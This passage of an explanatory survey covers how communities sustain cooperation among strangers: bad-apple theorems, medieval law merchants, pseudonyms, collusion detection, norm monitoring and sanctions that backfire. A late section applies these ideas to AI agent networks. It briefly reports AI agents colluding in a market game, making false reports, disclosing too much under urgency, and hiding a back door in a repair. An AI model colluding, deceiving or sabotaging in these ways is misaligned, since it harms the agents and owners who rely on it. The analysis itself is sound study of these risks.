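A more forgiving rule might seem to solve this, for example one that tolerates a few defectors and ends cooperation only when there are too many. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no rule of any kind works in a large anonymous group, under these assumptions:

- Agents meet at random, and an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action.
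- Every agent is either rational, meaning that it maximises its own expected payoff, or bad, meaning that it always defects.
- Agents know how likely each number of bad agents is, but not the actual number.
- The distribution of that number is "smooth", so that having one more bad agent is about as likely as not having it.

In that case, as the group grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own) approaches what agents would get if they all defected. This holds no matter how patient the agents are or how good their information is about how many agents defected in the past.

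A rational agent can imitate a bad one. Because agents are anonymous, nobody can single out the imitator for punishment, and the group looks exactly like a group with one more bad agent. The imitator therefore loses only as much as everyone would lose if there were one more bad agent.

A group of 1,000 agents, each with a 5 per cent chance of being bad, could cooperate fully as long as no more than 50 defect and stop completely at 51. An extra defector then makes a difference only if exactly 50 others are defecting. No single number of bad agents has more than about a 6 per cent chance of occurring, so an agent that imitated the bad ones would usually go unpunished. Moving the limit does not help, and reducing cooperation gradually makes each step too small to deter anyone. Uncertainty about the number of bad agents does more damage than the number itself. If everybody knew that there were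 exactly 50, the same limit would work, because the 51st defector would always end cooperation.

The earlier draft by Sugaya and Wolitzky contains a simple version of the limit for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

average payoff of rational agents ≤ (1 + g) / min(g, h) × Δ

Here g is the gain from defecting instead of cooperating when the partner cooperates, and h is the loss from cooperating instead of defecting when the partner defects. Full cooperation is worth 1 and universal defection 0. Δ measures how much one more bad agent changes the distribution. If agents are bad independently, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of bad agents among an agent's potential partners. With the payoffs used here, g and h are both 1, so the average cannot exceed 2Δ.

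| Group size, 5% chance of being bad | Δ | Highest possible average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

These are upper limits, and an actual group may do much worse. Even a very large group with only one bad agent on average cannot exceed about 0.74.

The theorem covers groups in which any two agents are about equally likely to meet. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend it to uneven matching, but with these payoffs the most likely pair can be at most about 1.4 times as likely to meet as the least likely pair. The theorem therefore does not rule out cooperation among neighbours who deal mostly with each other. It also assumes that rational agents care only about their payoffs, so a group whose members simply prefer to be honest could do better.

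Communities can limit the risk from bad agents by staying small. If a single bad agent destroys cooperation, and the gains from trade grow in proportion to the group, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the best size is roughly one divided by the probability that an agent is bad. That is about 20 agents when the probability is 5 per cent, and about 100 when it is 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, a group of 20 still has a 64 per cent chance of containing a bad agent, so most such groups would fail. Larger groups would offer more trade but fail even more often. Even patient and sensible people may therefore keep to small circles, because each new member might be a bad agent who destroys cooperation.

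### Names and blacklists

If agents can recognise each other, they can punish an agent that betrayed them and keep cooperating with everyone else. This is enough when the same pairs meet often. An agent that plays 1,000 rounds in a group of 100 meets each partner about ten times and can treat each relationship separately. In a group of 100,000, it has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting a particular agent at all, so its own memory of past partners rarely helps.

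Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that being able to recognise each other does not restore cooperation in the larger group if agents cannot talk. Each round, an agent learns only whether its partner cooperated. Tracking the conduct of 100,000 agents therefore takes on the order of 100,000 rounds, and punishment that far in the future does not deter agents who stay for only 1,000 rounds.

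Conversation solves the problem because partners can exchange everything they know at each meeting. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a strategy in which each agent keeps a blacklist of agents it believes have defected against a rational player. Partners share their lists before they choose an action, and each defects against anyone on its own list. A name can reach nearly all 100,000 agents in about 20 rounds, because the number of agents who know it almost doubles each round at first. The news spreads no faster than contagion would, but it names the culprit, so the innocent can go on cooperating.

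Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation requires messages detailed enough to describe the individual reputations of a sizeable share of the population, so a general warning that some agents cheat would not be enough. The simple blacklist also fails in the unlikely event that most agents are bad, and fear of that event could make cooperation break down even when it has not happened. A more complicated version avoids this by having agents cooperate only once they have learned that enough others are rational.

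A record must also lead to a consequence that bad agents cannot escape. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) considers a large group that relies on voluntary contributions to a public good when some members never contribute. Rewarding known contributors does not make it possible to provide the good, but penalizing non-contributors can. In trade, refusing to deal with someone already penalizes them, but free riders are hard to exclude from clean air or a public road.

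### A judge with no power to punish

Word of mouth is slow to organise in a market that people visit a few times a year. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled a solution based on the private judges, known as law merchants, who settled disputes at medieval trade fairs. The judge keeps a central record but has no police to enforce his decisions. Every trade goes through the following steps:

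1. Before trading, each trader can pay a fee to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders either deal honestly or cheat.
3. A trader who was cheated can pay a second fee to bring a complaint, but only if he made the inquiry in the first step.
4. The judge establishes the facts and awards damages if the complaint is justified.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay.
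6. If he refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to the record.

Traders deal honestly when both have made the inquiry and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they cheat.

With the same payoffs as before, an inquiry fee of 0.1, a complaint fee of 0.5 and damages of 2, honest traders earn 0.9 each per round. A cheat gains 1 more than he would by dealing honestly but then pays 2 in damages, so cheating leaves him 1 worse off. If he refuses to pay, he keeps the 2 but gives up 0.9 in every later round, so paying is better if he expects at least three more trades. The victim spends 0.5 to recover 2, so complaining is worthwhile.

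The damages must therefore be larger than both the gain from cheating and the complaint fee, but smaller than the value of future trade, because a cheat who owed more than that would leave the market rather than pay. The inquiry fee must also be low enough to keep trade attractive. Traders have a reason to pay it, because a trader who skips the inquiry cannot complain and so can be cheated without penalty. This keeps the record in use without a subsidy.

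The system works just as well for 10,000 traders as for 20, as long as the judge can handle the cases. But it depends on his honesty. He could, for example, threaten to invent a judgment against a trader who refuses to bribe him. Milgrom, North and Weingast examine this problem. The judge's interest in future fees gives him some reason to stay honest.

Enforcement in the model can fail when some traders are malicious. A saboteur who doesn't care about future trade will refuse to pay, so the victim gets nothing back for the 0.5 he spent on a complaint. A victim who cares only about his own money will complain only if he thinks the cheat is more than 25 per cent likely to pay. If saboteurs are common enough, victims stop reporting and the record stays empty. Making complaints free, or paying a small reward for proven ones, would fix this but also encourage false accusations.

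### Records without a judge

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* shows more generally that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits everyone if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. The difficulty is deciding how to update them. An agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat is following the norm, so its label should not get worse. Whoever updates the label therefore has to know about the partner's past as well, and perhaps about the past of the partner's partners.

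Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, studied communities in which each agent's record contains only its own actions. In their main strategy, an agent is in good standing until it has defected a certain number of times. Two agents cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. Allowing several defections keeps an agent from losing its standing over one mistake.

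An agent in good standing now gets a mark whenever it defects, even against a cheat. The harm from a mark must be greater than g, the gain from exploiting an honest partner, or the agent will exploit honest partners. It must also be less than h, the loss from cooperating with a cheat, or the agent will cooperate with cheats to keep its record clean. With the payoffs used so far, g and h are both 1, so no mark can meet both conditions. If h were 3, any harm between 1 and 3 would work. Simple records can therefore support cooperation only when an agent loses more by being exploited than it gains by exploiting others.

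Encounters with permanent defectors gradually worsen such a record. If 5 per cent of agents are known cheats and an agent loses its standing after ten marks, an agent that has never betrayed anyone will lose its standing after roughly 200 encounters, just by refusing to cooperate with cheats. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky assume that agents leave over time and that newcomers with clean records replace them, so a population can still contain many agents in good standing. A real system could also let agents decline a deal without getting a mark.

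### Newcomers and cheap names

Giving newcomers clean records creates a problem if agents can return under new names. An agent that can change its name at will can betray its partner in every round and earn 2 each time, while honest agents earn 1. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick concluded that a community where agents can do this has to treat all newcomers badly, including the honest ones.

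In the dues-paying arrangement, established members exploit a newcomer at first, and the newcomer accepts this to earn its place. With the payoffs used here, an agent that cheats and changes its name gains 1, then loses 1 in the next round instead of earning 1. That setback of 2 is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is greater than 50%.

The dues are partly a transfer from the newcomer, who loses 1, to the established member, who gets 2. But the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2, so each newcomer reduces the community's total by 1. That loss is about 2 per cent of what agents could have earned if they stay for 50 rounds, and 20 per cent if they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick prove that when names are free, agents have limited lives and mistakes sometimes happen, no other equilibrium in a large population achieves significantly more cooperation. Distrust of newcomers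 is excessive in that most of them are honest, but a community that dropped it would attract cheats.

An entry fee would let the community trust newcomers immediately, but it would also keep out agents that expect to earn too little to justify it. Friedman and Resnick also propose free names that nobody can replace. An authority would issue each person one name per community, using encryption so that it could not tell which name belonged to whom.

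These remedies deter opportunists by making it unprofitable to start again under a new name. Under the dues-paying arrangement, a malicious agent might still let others exploit it every other round so that it could betray someone in the rounds between. Irreplaceable names would limit it to one reputation, as long as it could not borrow or steal someone else's.

### Liars and colluders

The records discussed so far have been accurate, but when records consist of agents' reports about each other, a cheat can also lie. *Believing others* (Sen, 2002) tested this in a simulation with 100 agents, each with 500 packages to deliver. An agent could ask another to carry a package going in the same direction. Reciprocators tended to help agents that had helped them, while selfish agents accepted help but never gave it. An agent working alone needed about 2,000 units of time.

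When reciprocators relied only on their own experience and helped strangers readily, selfish agents finished faster than reciprocators, whatever the mix of agents. Sen then let reciprocators add up every agent's balance with the agent asking for help. Each balance was the help received from that agent minus the help given to it. This exposed selfish agents early and nearly stopped the exploitation, as long as everyone told the truth.

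Sen tested two kinds of liar. The first kind lied on their own, giving bad reports about anyone who had helped them. They did little damage until they made up about half the group, at which point reciprocators stopped helping each other. *Believing Others*, by Sen, Biswas and Debnath, reports an earlier version of the experiment in which this threshold was about 35 per cent, so it seems to depend on the details of the simulation.

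Colluding liars also praised each other, and they overwhelmed the reciprocators once they made up more than about 20 per cent of the group. Each colluder gave every other colluder a balance of 10, so with 20 colluders, each had 190 points of false praise. A colluder's total became negative only after honest agents had lost more than 190 points by helping it. At worst, reciprocators did about 75 per cent more work than if they had never cooperated.

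The fix was to count reports only from agents that had helped the listener more than it had helped them. With half the group colluding, reciprocators then finished in about 1,630 units of time and colluders in about 1,944, which was hardly better than working alone. Agents need time to learn who is helpful, and colluders did slightly better when each agent had only a few packages to deliver. Colluders also came out ahead in a group of 500, because each reciprocator lost a little to many colluders.

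Sen assumes that helpful agents are honest, but acknowledges that this may not hold in practice. A saboteur could carry a few packages so that others listen to its reports, and then lie about honest agents to ruin their reputations. Sen suggests keeping separate scores for how helpful an agent is and how truthful its reports are.

Larger systems cannot rely on each agent's own experience with the raters. EigenTrust, an algorithm from file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves rated highly, much as Google's PageRank does with links between web pages. Colluders can still raise each other's scores. The usual protection is a list of agents known in advance to be trustworthy, which a community of strangers may not have.

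Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, look for groups whose members rate each other highly while others rate them poorly. They measure the similarity of two agents by

(a + b) / (2 × (0.1 + |a − b|))

where a and b are the ratings the two give each other, from 0 to 1. If both give 0.9, their similarity is 9. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, it is about 0.7. The method sorts similar agents into clusters, calculates the average reputation of each cluster, removes those below a threshold, and repeats the calculation with the agents that remain.

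Repeating the method matters because one group of colluders can raise another's reputation. In an example with eight agents in four pairs, the pairs start with average reputations of 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.12, and the threshold is 0.11. The method first removes the third pair, which had been praising the second. Without that praise, the second pair's average falls to 0.10, so the method removes it too.

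The example also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the threshold, which the network's administrator chooses. The fourth pair was innocent but began at 0.12, the same as the second pair. With a threshold of 0.13, the first step would have removed both.

In simulations with 10,000 agents, a quarter of them malicious colluders, 97 per cent of the agents the method flagged were colluders, compared with 77 per cent for an earlier method by the same researchers. If both methods caught all 2,500 colluders, the new one would wrongly accuse about 80 honest agents and the old one about 750. The old method did much worse when colluders were rarer, and at one point only 15 per cent of the agents it flagged were colluders.

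Cotronei and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real data, and their colluders did nothing to hide. Colluders could evade the similarity measure by forming a ring in which each praised the next and gave the previous one a low rating, because no two of them would look similar.

### Identity, deposits and reputation for AI agents

AI agents that belong to different owners and meet on open networks may have no common authority to identify them, no shared record of their conduct and no common way to settle payments. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for such networks. Many proposals address these problems with a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together and that none can easily alter alone.

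One example is ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025. It has one registry for agents' identities, a second for feedback from clients and a third for independent checks of their work. Agents that perform those checks can put up a deposit, which they lose if they are dishonest. The proposal acknowledges that an attacker could inflate a reputation with fake identities, and leaves others to build the scoring systems that would have to deal with this.

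Identity, deposits and reputation can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A deposit works like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, except that honest agents get it back. If every identity requires a deposit of 10, an honest agent ties up 10, while an attacker that wants 20 identities to praise each other ties up 200. A good reputation can then reduce the deposit an agent needs, and a lasting identity gives the agent a reputation to lose. But each of the three relies on an assumption that a malicious agent can try to break.

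| Part | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | one owner cannot cheaply obtain many names, and the agent behind a name stays the same | an owner creates more agents, or replaces the model behind a trusted name |
| Deposit | somebody can establish that an agent broke the rules, and the deposit exceeds what it gains by doing so | the harm goes unnoticed, or the agent values the harm more than the money |
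| Reputation | reports are true, and past conduct predicts future conduct | colluders praise each other, or a saboteur waits for a valuable target |

Judging an agent by its record assumes that the same agent is still behind the name. This assumption is harder to satisfy for software than for a medieval merchant, because an owner can change an agent's model or instructions overnight. The new version would inherit the old version's record.

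A blockchain can prevent anyone from quietly deleting a complaint, and it can release a payment automatically when agreed conditions are met. But Zhu and colleagues caution that it cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct, whether the information it retrieved is true or whether its use of a tool is safe. If a contract pays for a software repair as soon as the repair passes its tests, it will pay even if the repair contains a hidden back door. A blockchain can therefore keep the records that the judge keeps in the medieval model, but someone still has to judge the disputes.

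There is little evidence that such combinations withstand attack. The survey matches risks to mechanisms but does not test the mechanisms. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations of false reporting tested reputation scores against malicious language-model agents, but did not combine the scores with deposits. A convincing test would let attackers buy identities, build up good records, praise each other and choose when to attack. It would also measure how many honest newcomers the system turned away.

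## What regulation by norms costs

Enforcing norms among strangers can turn away honest newcomers. Someone also has to supply the resources for monitoring, rules can block useful work, and sanctions can hit honest agents or make them less willing to cooperate. Some of these drawbacks follow from arithmetic or incentives and would affect any agents, while others may depend on how people feel about being controlled.

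### Paying for monitoring

Yan and colleagues point out that having a single authority enforce every norm becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems. The agents can monitor each other instead, but checking takes effort, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others. Fines could fund the checks, but an agent can avoid a fine by leaving and returning under a new name.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme that pays for monitoring out of users' fees. In its example, agents post content on a website whose operator could be sued for abusive or illegal posts. Each post costs its author one token. Before the post appears, agents that are short of tokens can volunteer to check it, and the one chosen earns tokens only if it finds a violation. If one post in 20 breaks the rules by accident, the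 reward is 20 tokens, so a checker earns an average of one token per check, enough to publish one post. The reward comes from another agent's tokens, which keeps the total constant. The total matters because hardly anyone would bother to check posts if there were too many tokens, and agents often could not afford to post if there were too few.

Alechina and colleagues prove that if violations are accidental and the agents are numerous and patient enough, the agents can sustain a system in which they check every post. They also prove that this is impossible when violations are deliberate. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then find nothing and earn nothing, so they would approve posts without reading them, and agents would again gain from submitting bad posts.

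The scheme can still make deliberate violations as rare as the designer wants by checking a random share of posts. If a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one κ, the share to check is 1 − 1/κ. That is half of all posts if a bad one is worth 2, and 90 per cent if it is worth 10. An author then earns 1 on average from either kind of post. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations, such as one in 100, and pays checkers 100 tokens for each violation they find.

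The number of checks therefore depends on how tempting a violation is, and a community that tolerates one violation in 1,000 posts checks no more posts than one that tolerates one in ten. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the tokens quickly reached the distribution that the scheme needs and stayed close to it. The scheme divides the work of checking among the agents but does not remove it. It also relies on agents finding violations, so it would stop working if nobody broke the rules.

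A saboteur may value a bad post more than the designer expects. If it values a bad post at 10 and the system checks only half of all posts, it gains an average of 5 per attempt, although the checks still block half of its bad posts. Saboteurs could also volunteer as checkers and approve each other's posts. Alechina and colleagues prove that small groups cannot increase their payoffs by colluding, but saboteurs may not care about their payoffs.

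### Rules that forbid too much

A rule can waste a lot of effort even when everybody obeys it. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, consider robots that move around a square grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse, and must not collide. If the robots cannot sense each other, one safe law makes them all follow a single winding route through every point on the grid without stopping. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a robot must then take 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it. If it had the grid to itself, it would need one step, and no trip would take more than 198.

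Shoham and Tennenholtz's second law is for robots that can see others one step away. It sets up a network of one-way main roads and gives priority at each junction to the first robot to arrive. Between the main roads, other rules prevent collisions. The robots can then plan their own routes, which are close to the shortest possible when there are few robots for the size of the grid. The law can be less strict because the robots have better information.

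A good law has to prevent conflicts while leaving every agent able to reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every large case. With 20 situations and four possible actions in each, a designer could choose among 2^80 sets of prohibitions, or about a million billion billion. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify conditions that make the problem manageable, and people can often write a decent law by hand, as they did for the robots. The result therefore limits automatic design, but good laws may still exist in the difficult cases.

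Even a well-designed rule can forbid something useful that its author did not foresee. A software project that requires two reviewers for every change may be slow to fix a security hole that attackers are already using. The project could make an exception for emergencies, but attackers could fake them. The language-model agents that Xu and colleagues tested were more likely to disclose too much when a request was urgent.

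Another remedy is to forbid less. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing the law that restricts agents as little as possible while still letting them achieve their goals. Agents then have the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or aims change. Yan and colleagues describe a process in which one component tracks whether sanctions are working and another updates the norms. This process would more easily detect rules that agents often break than rules that block useful work, because nobody sees the benefits of work that was never done. Similarly, a community can't see what a partner it refused would have contributed.

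These laws also rely on agents to obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that agents with different designers may not, because obeying some laws may be irrational for them. On the winding route, the robots cannot see each other, so if one stops, the next may run into it. One saboteur could therefore disrupt a system that works when everyone complies. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the robots sensors and make them cautious, which the law was supposed to make unnecessary.

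### Punishing honest agents

Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are malicious, and a detector flags 90 per cent of malicious agents and 5 per cent of honest ones. On average, it flags 45 malicious agents and 47.5 honest ones. Slightly more than half of the flagged agents are honest, even though the detector is fairly accurate, because honest agents outnumber malicious ones 19 to 1.

The table repeats the calculation for other proportions of malicious agents. The last two columns show the total result of dealing once with each agent, if an honest one brings a gain of 2 and a malicious one a loss of 8.

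| Malicious agents | Malicious agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Honest share of those flagged | Deal with everyone | Exclude flagged agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% | 1,900 | 1,873 |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% | 1,500 | 1,765 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% | 1,000 | 1,630 |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% | 0 | 1,360 |

When 5 per cent of agents are malicious, excluding flagged agents is worthwhile even though most of them are honest. An agent that dealt with a flagged agent would lose 2.9 on average, because the harm from a malicious partner is much larger than the gain from an honest one. Exclusion does more harm than good only when fewer than about 1.4 per cent of agents are malicious. If each excluded honest agent also loses 2, this threshold rises to about 2.7 per cent.

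Declining a deal with a flagged agent is easier to justify than fining it. Refusal prevents a likely loss, while a fine harms the honest half of the flagged agents and protects the group only if it deters future violations. Detection errors also weaken deterrence. With a fine of 10, a malicious agent expects to pay 9 and an honest one 0.5, so breaking the rule raises the expected fine by 8.5. If the detector flagged 40 per cent of honest agents, breaking the rule would raise it by only 5.

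Frequent checks make false accusations more common. If the detector checks every agent once a month and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 46 per cent of honest agents at least once within a year. A permanent ban after a single flag would soon exclude much of the community.

A second check of the flagged agents corrects most of these mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, only 2.4 honest agents and 40.5 malicious ones fail both checks. Honest agents then make up 6 per cent of those punished instead of 51 per cent, although 9.5 malicious agents escape instead of 5. The second check adds little work because the group repeats it for only about 93 of the 1,000 agents. But an honest agent that looks suspicious because it works at odd hours will probably look suspicious again, so the second check should use different evidence.

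### Sanctions in the wrong hands

Agents can also punish honest partners on purpose. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had people in 16 cities play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish each other. Some participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, and how common this was varied widely between cities. Revenge for earlier punishment may explain part of it. A software agent might not want revenge, but a malicious one has its own reason to punish those who cooperate.

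In the seven-agent game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, a saboteur that contributes nothing deprives the other six agents of about 27 tokens in total and keeps 15.4 tokens that it would have lost by contributing. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the victim, so if the saboteur could spend all 15.4 on punishing contributors, it would destroy another 46, nearly tripling the damage.

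A false accusation, like those in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, can do the same harm without any payment. Requiring evidence would help. Alechina and colleagues assume that a checker who finds a violation can prove it to others almost instantly, which would prevent false accusations in their system. But a malicious checker could still approve a bad post, because an approval requires no proof.

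A group can limit this risk by choosing two checkers at random and publishing a post only if both approve. If 5 per cent of checkers are malicious, the chance that both are is about one in 400, instead of one in 20 with a single checker. This doubles the work and, unless rejections also require proof, nearly doubles the chance that a malicious checker can block a good post. It also fails if one attacker controls many of the volunteer agents.

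### When sanctions reduce goodwill

Most laboratory experiments find that people contribute more to a common fund when they can punish those who don't contribute. But many people cooperate without any threat of punishment, and a sanction can make them less willing to cooperate.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) studied a game in which a principal could set a minimum level of performance before an agent decided how much to do. Most agents did less for a principal who set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. Setting a minimum still sometimes benefited the principal, because it forced the least willing agents to do more.

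For example, suppose seven in ten agents would voluntarily do 30 units of work and the rest would do none, for an average of 21. A required minimum of 10 makes the unwilling agents do 10, but if the willing ones resent it and do only 15, the average falls to 13.5. If the minimum is 25 and every agent does exactly that, the average rises to 25. A weak control can therefore reduce the average even when a strict one would raise it.

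A fine can have a similar effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels for each child collected ten or more minutes late, and they removed it 12 weeks later. The table shows the average number of late collections per centre per week.

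| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After its removal (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled while the fine was in place and stayed high after it ended. The fine was small, at about $2.70, while a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have begun to treat the extra time as a service they were buying.

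Gneezy and Rustichini suggest another explanation that does not involve guilt. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared a serious consequence, such as losing their child's place. They may then have taken the fine as a sign that 10 shekels was the worst the centre would do. If they still believed this after the fine was removed, that could explain why lateness stayed high.

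The second explanation would apply to any agent that reasons about consequences. Suppose a betrayal earns 10, and an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the group will respond with a ban, which would make it lose 100. The expected loss of 20 is larger than the gain, so the agent stays honest. If the group then announces that the penalty is a fine of 5, the agent learns that it would still gain 5 from a betrayal. A community that introduces a mild sanction should therefore make clear that it still has harsher ones.

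The evidence that fines backfire is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness again rose with the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late at the start. But in other researchers' online survey about a similar situation, respondents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it was gone. The survey does not refute the original result, because it used different people and conditions and what people say they would do may differ from their behaviour, but it suggests that fines may backfire only in some settings.

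A sanction can also reduce people's trust in each other. *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Daele and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants who had experienced a sanctioning system trusted their fellow group members less than those who had not. Cooperation also suffered if trust had been high to begin with. A likely reason is that when people see others cooperate under threat, they attribute the cooperation to the threat. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006) adds that the harm depends on how much people trust each other and the authority that imposes the sanctions.

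Sanctions may also push people towards other ways of defecting, even if they don't resent the sanctions. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006), a sanction reduced the group's welfare when people had another way to defect and did not expect others to cooperate. Similarly, a saboteur facing a penalty for submitting malicious code might instead flood the maintainer with useless reports.

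### Enforcement and honest partners

Enforcement can change the share of people who are honest, as well as how those people behave. In *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001), a first player decides whether to enter a contract and a second player decides whether to honour it. Each gets 1 if the contract is honoured and 0 if there is no contract. If the second player breaks the contract, a court enforces it with probability *p*. If the court enforces it, the first player still gets 1 and the second gets 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the trial. If the court does not, the first player gets −*a* and the second gets 1 + *b*.

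Some second players always honour contracts, and others do so only when doing so earns them more. Bohnet and colleagues assume that the first player can tell which type it faces, and that the type that earns more becomes more common over time. The next table uses a = 1, b = 1.5 and c = 0.5.

| Chance of enforcement | First player's response to a dishonest partner | Dishonest partner earns | Honest partner earns | Effect on honesty |
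|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | refuses | 0 | 1 | it spreads |
| 60% | enters the contract | 1.3 | 1 | it declines |
| 90% | enters the contract, and the partner honours it | 1 | 1 | no change |

With weak enforcement, the first player would lose 0.4 on average by dealing with a dishonest partner, so it deals only with honest ones. With medium enforcement, it gains 0.2 even if the partner breaks the contract, so it deals with both types, and dishonest partners then earn more than honest ones. With strong enforcement, breaking a contract is unprofitable, so both types behave alike. In this example, honesty declines when the chance of enforcement is between 50 and 75 per cent.

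Bohnet and colleagues also tested the model in a laboratory experiment, which supported its prediction about when honesty would decline. The mechanism could also operate among software agents if their owners copy the most profitable ones, because it does not depend on resentment. But it works only if the first player can recognise honest partners. Otherwise, weak enforcement gives honest partners no advantage, and the first player may refuse to deal with anyone.

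Stronger enforcement can also make trust more useful. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, set up experimental markets in which seven employers made offers to ten workers over 15 periods. Employers first saw examples of real effort choices by workers in earlier sessions, which were trustworthy in the high-trust markets and untrustworthy in the low-trust ones.

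Under weak enforcement, employers could break their wage promises and could not recognise workers they had met before. Medium enforcement made the promises binding, and strong enforcement also let employers track each worker's past performance. Better enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade in the high-trust markets but had little or no effect in the low-trust ones. Under strong enforcement, trusting employers offered high wages to workers who had performed well, and many of these workers responded with more effort. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they never found out which workers would have worked harder for higher wages.

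These results do not directly contradict those of Bohnet and colleagues, because the stronger rules constrained employers and made workers' records visible rather than punishing workers. In another treatment, Bartling and colleagues showed that strong enough enforcement can replace trust. A group that improves its rules but stops short of that level and remains suspicious may spend resources on enforcement and gain little.

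### What is known about AI agents

Language models learn from human writing, so they might react to control as people do, but the experiments described so far provide little evidence either way. The closest evidence comes from the market game by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the written prohibition. This resembles a backlash, but the rule carried no penalty, the other two models did not react the same way when paired with themselves, and the difference could be chance.

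The experiment also tested enforced fines but never removed them, so it cannot show whether the models would then have behaved worse than if there had never been a fine. A version of the day-care study would test this by having one group of agents play without a fine, then with one, then without it again, while a second group played without one throughout. Clearing the agents' memory before the last stage would help separate what they had learned about the fine from any lasting change in their behaviour.

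### How distrust and regulation sustain each other

Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer (2010) found that countries with less trust tend to have more government regulation. In their model, distrust increases the demand for regulation, and regulation discourages people from building trust, so a society can stay stuck with low trust and heavy regulation. The correlation fits the model but doesn't show which causes which, and a third factor such as corruption could contribute to both.

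Laboratory evidence supports part of this loop. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005), people who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly whatever feedback they received. The system also made them more pessimistic about achieving the best result for the group. Mulder and colleagues conclude that a sanctioning system can create the need for itself and may be hard to reverse. Bohnet and colleagues similarly expect that where medium enforcement has driven out honesty, people will ask for more law because they can no longer rely on each other.

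The loop can also arise without any change in people's attitudes. The compensation rule from the section on rules and sanctions costs 0.35 per encounter. Suppose the threat of losing a deposit makes every partner behave well, so that each encounter under the rule yields 1.65. Trust alone would yield more if over 96.5 per cent of partners were honest, but an agent that believes the figure is 60 per cent will keep the rule. Honest and opportunistic partners behave identically under it, so even a thousand good encounters leave the agent's estimate unchanged. If 99 per cent of partners are in fact honest, trust alone would yield 1.9, and the agent gives up 0.25 in every encounter without finding out.

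Suspending the rule would provide evidence, but that evidence may be misleading. After the fine ended in Haifa, parents were late more than twice as often as before it began, so a manager who looked only at those weeks might have concluded that the centres needed a stricter rule. The centres that never had a fine showed much better how parents behave without one. A community can preserve such a comparison by first introducing a new rule in only part of its activity, preferably where a malicious agent could do the most damage. If agents behave well in the rest of the activity, the community has less reason to extend the rule.
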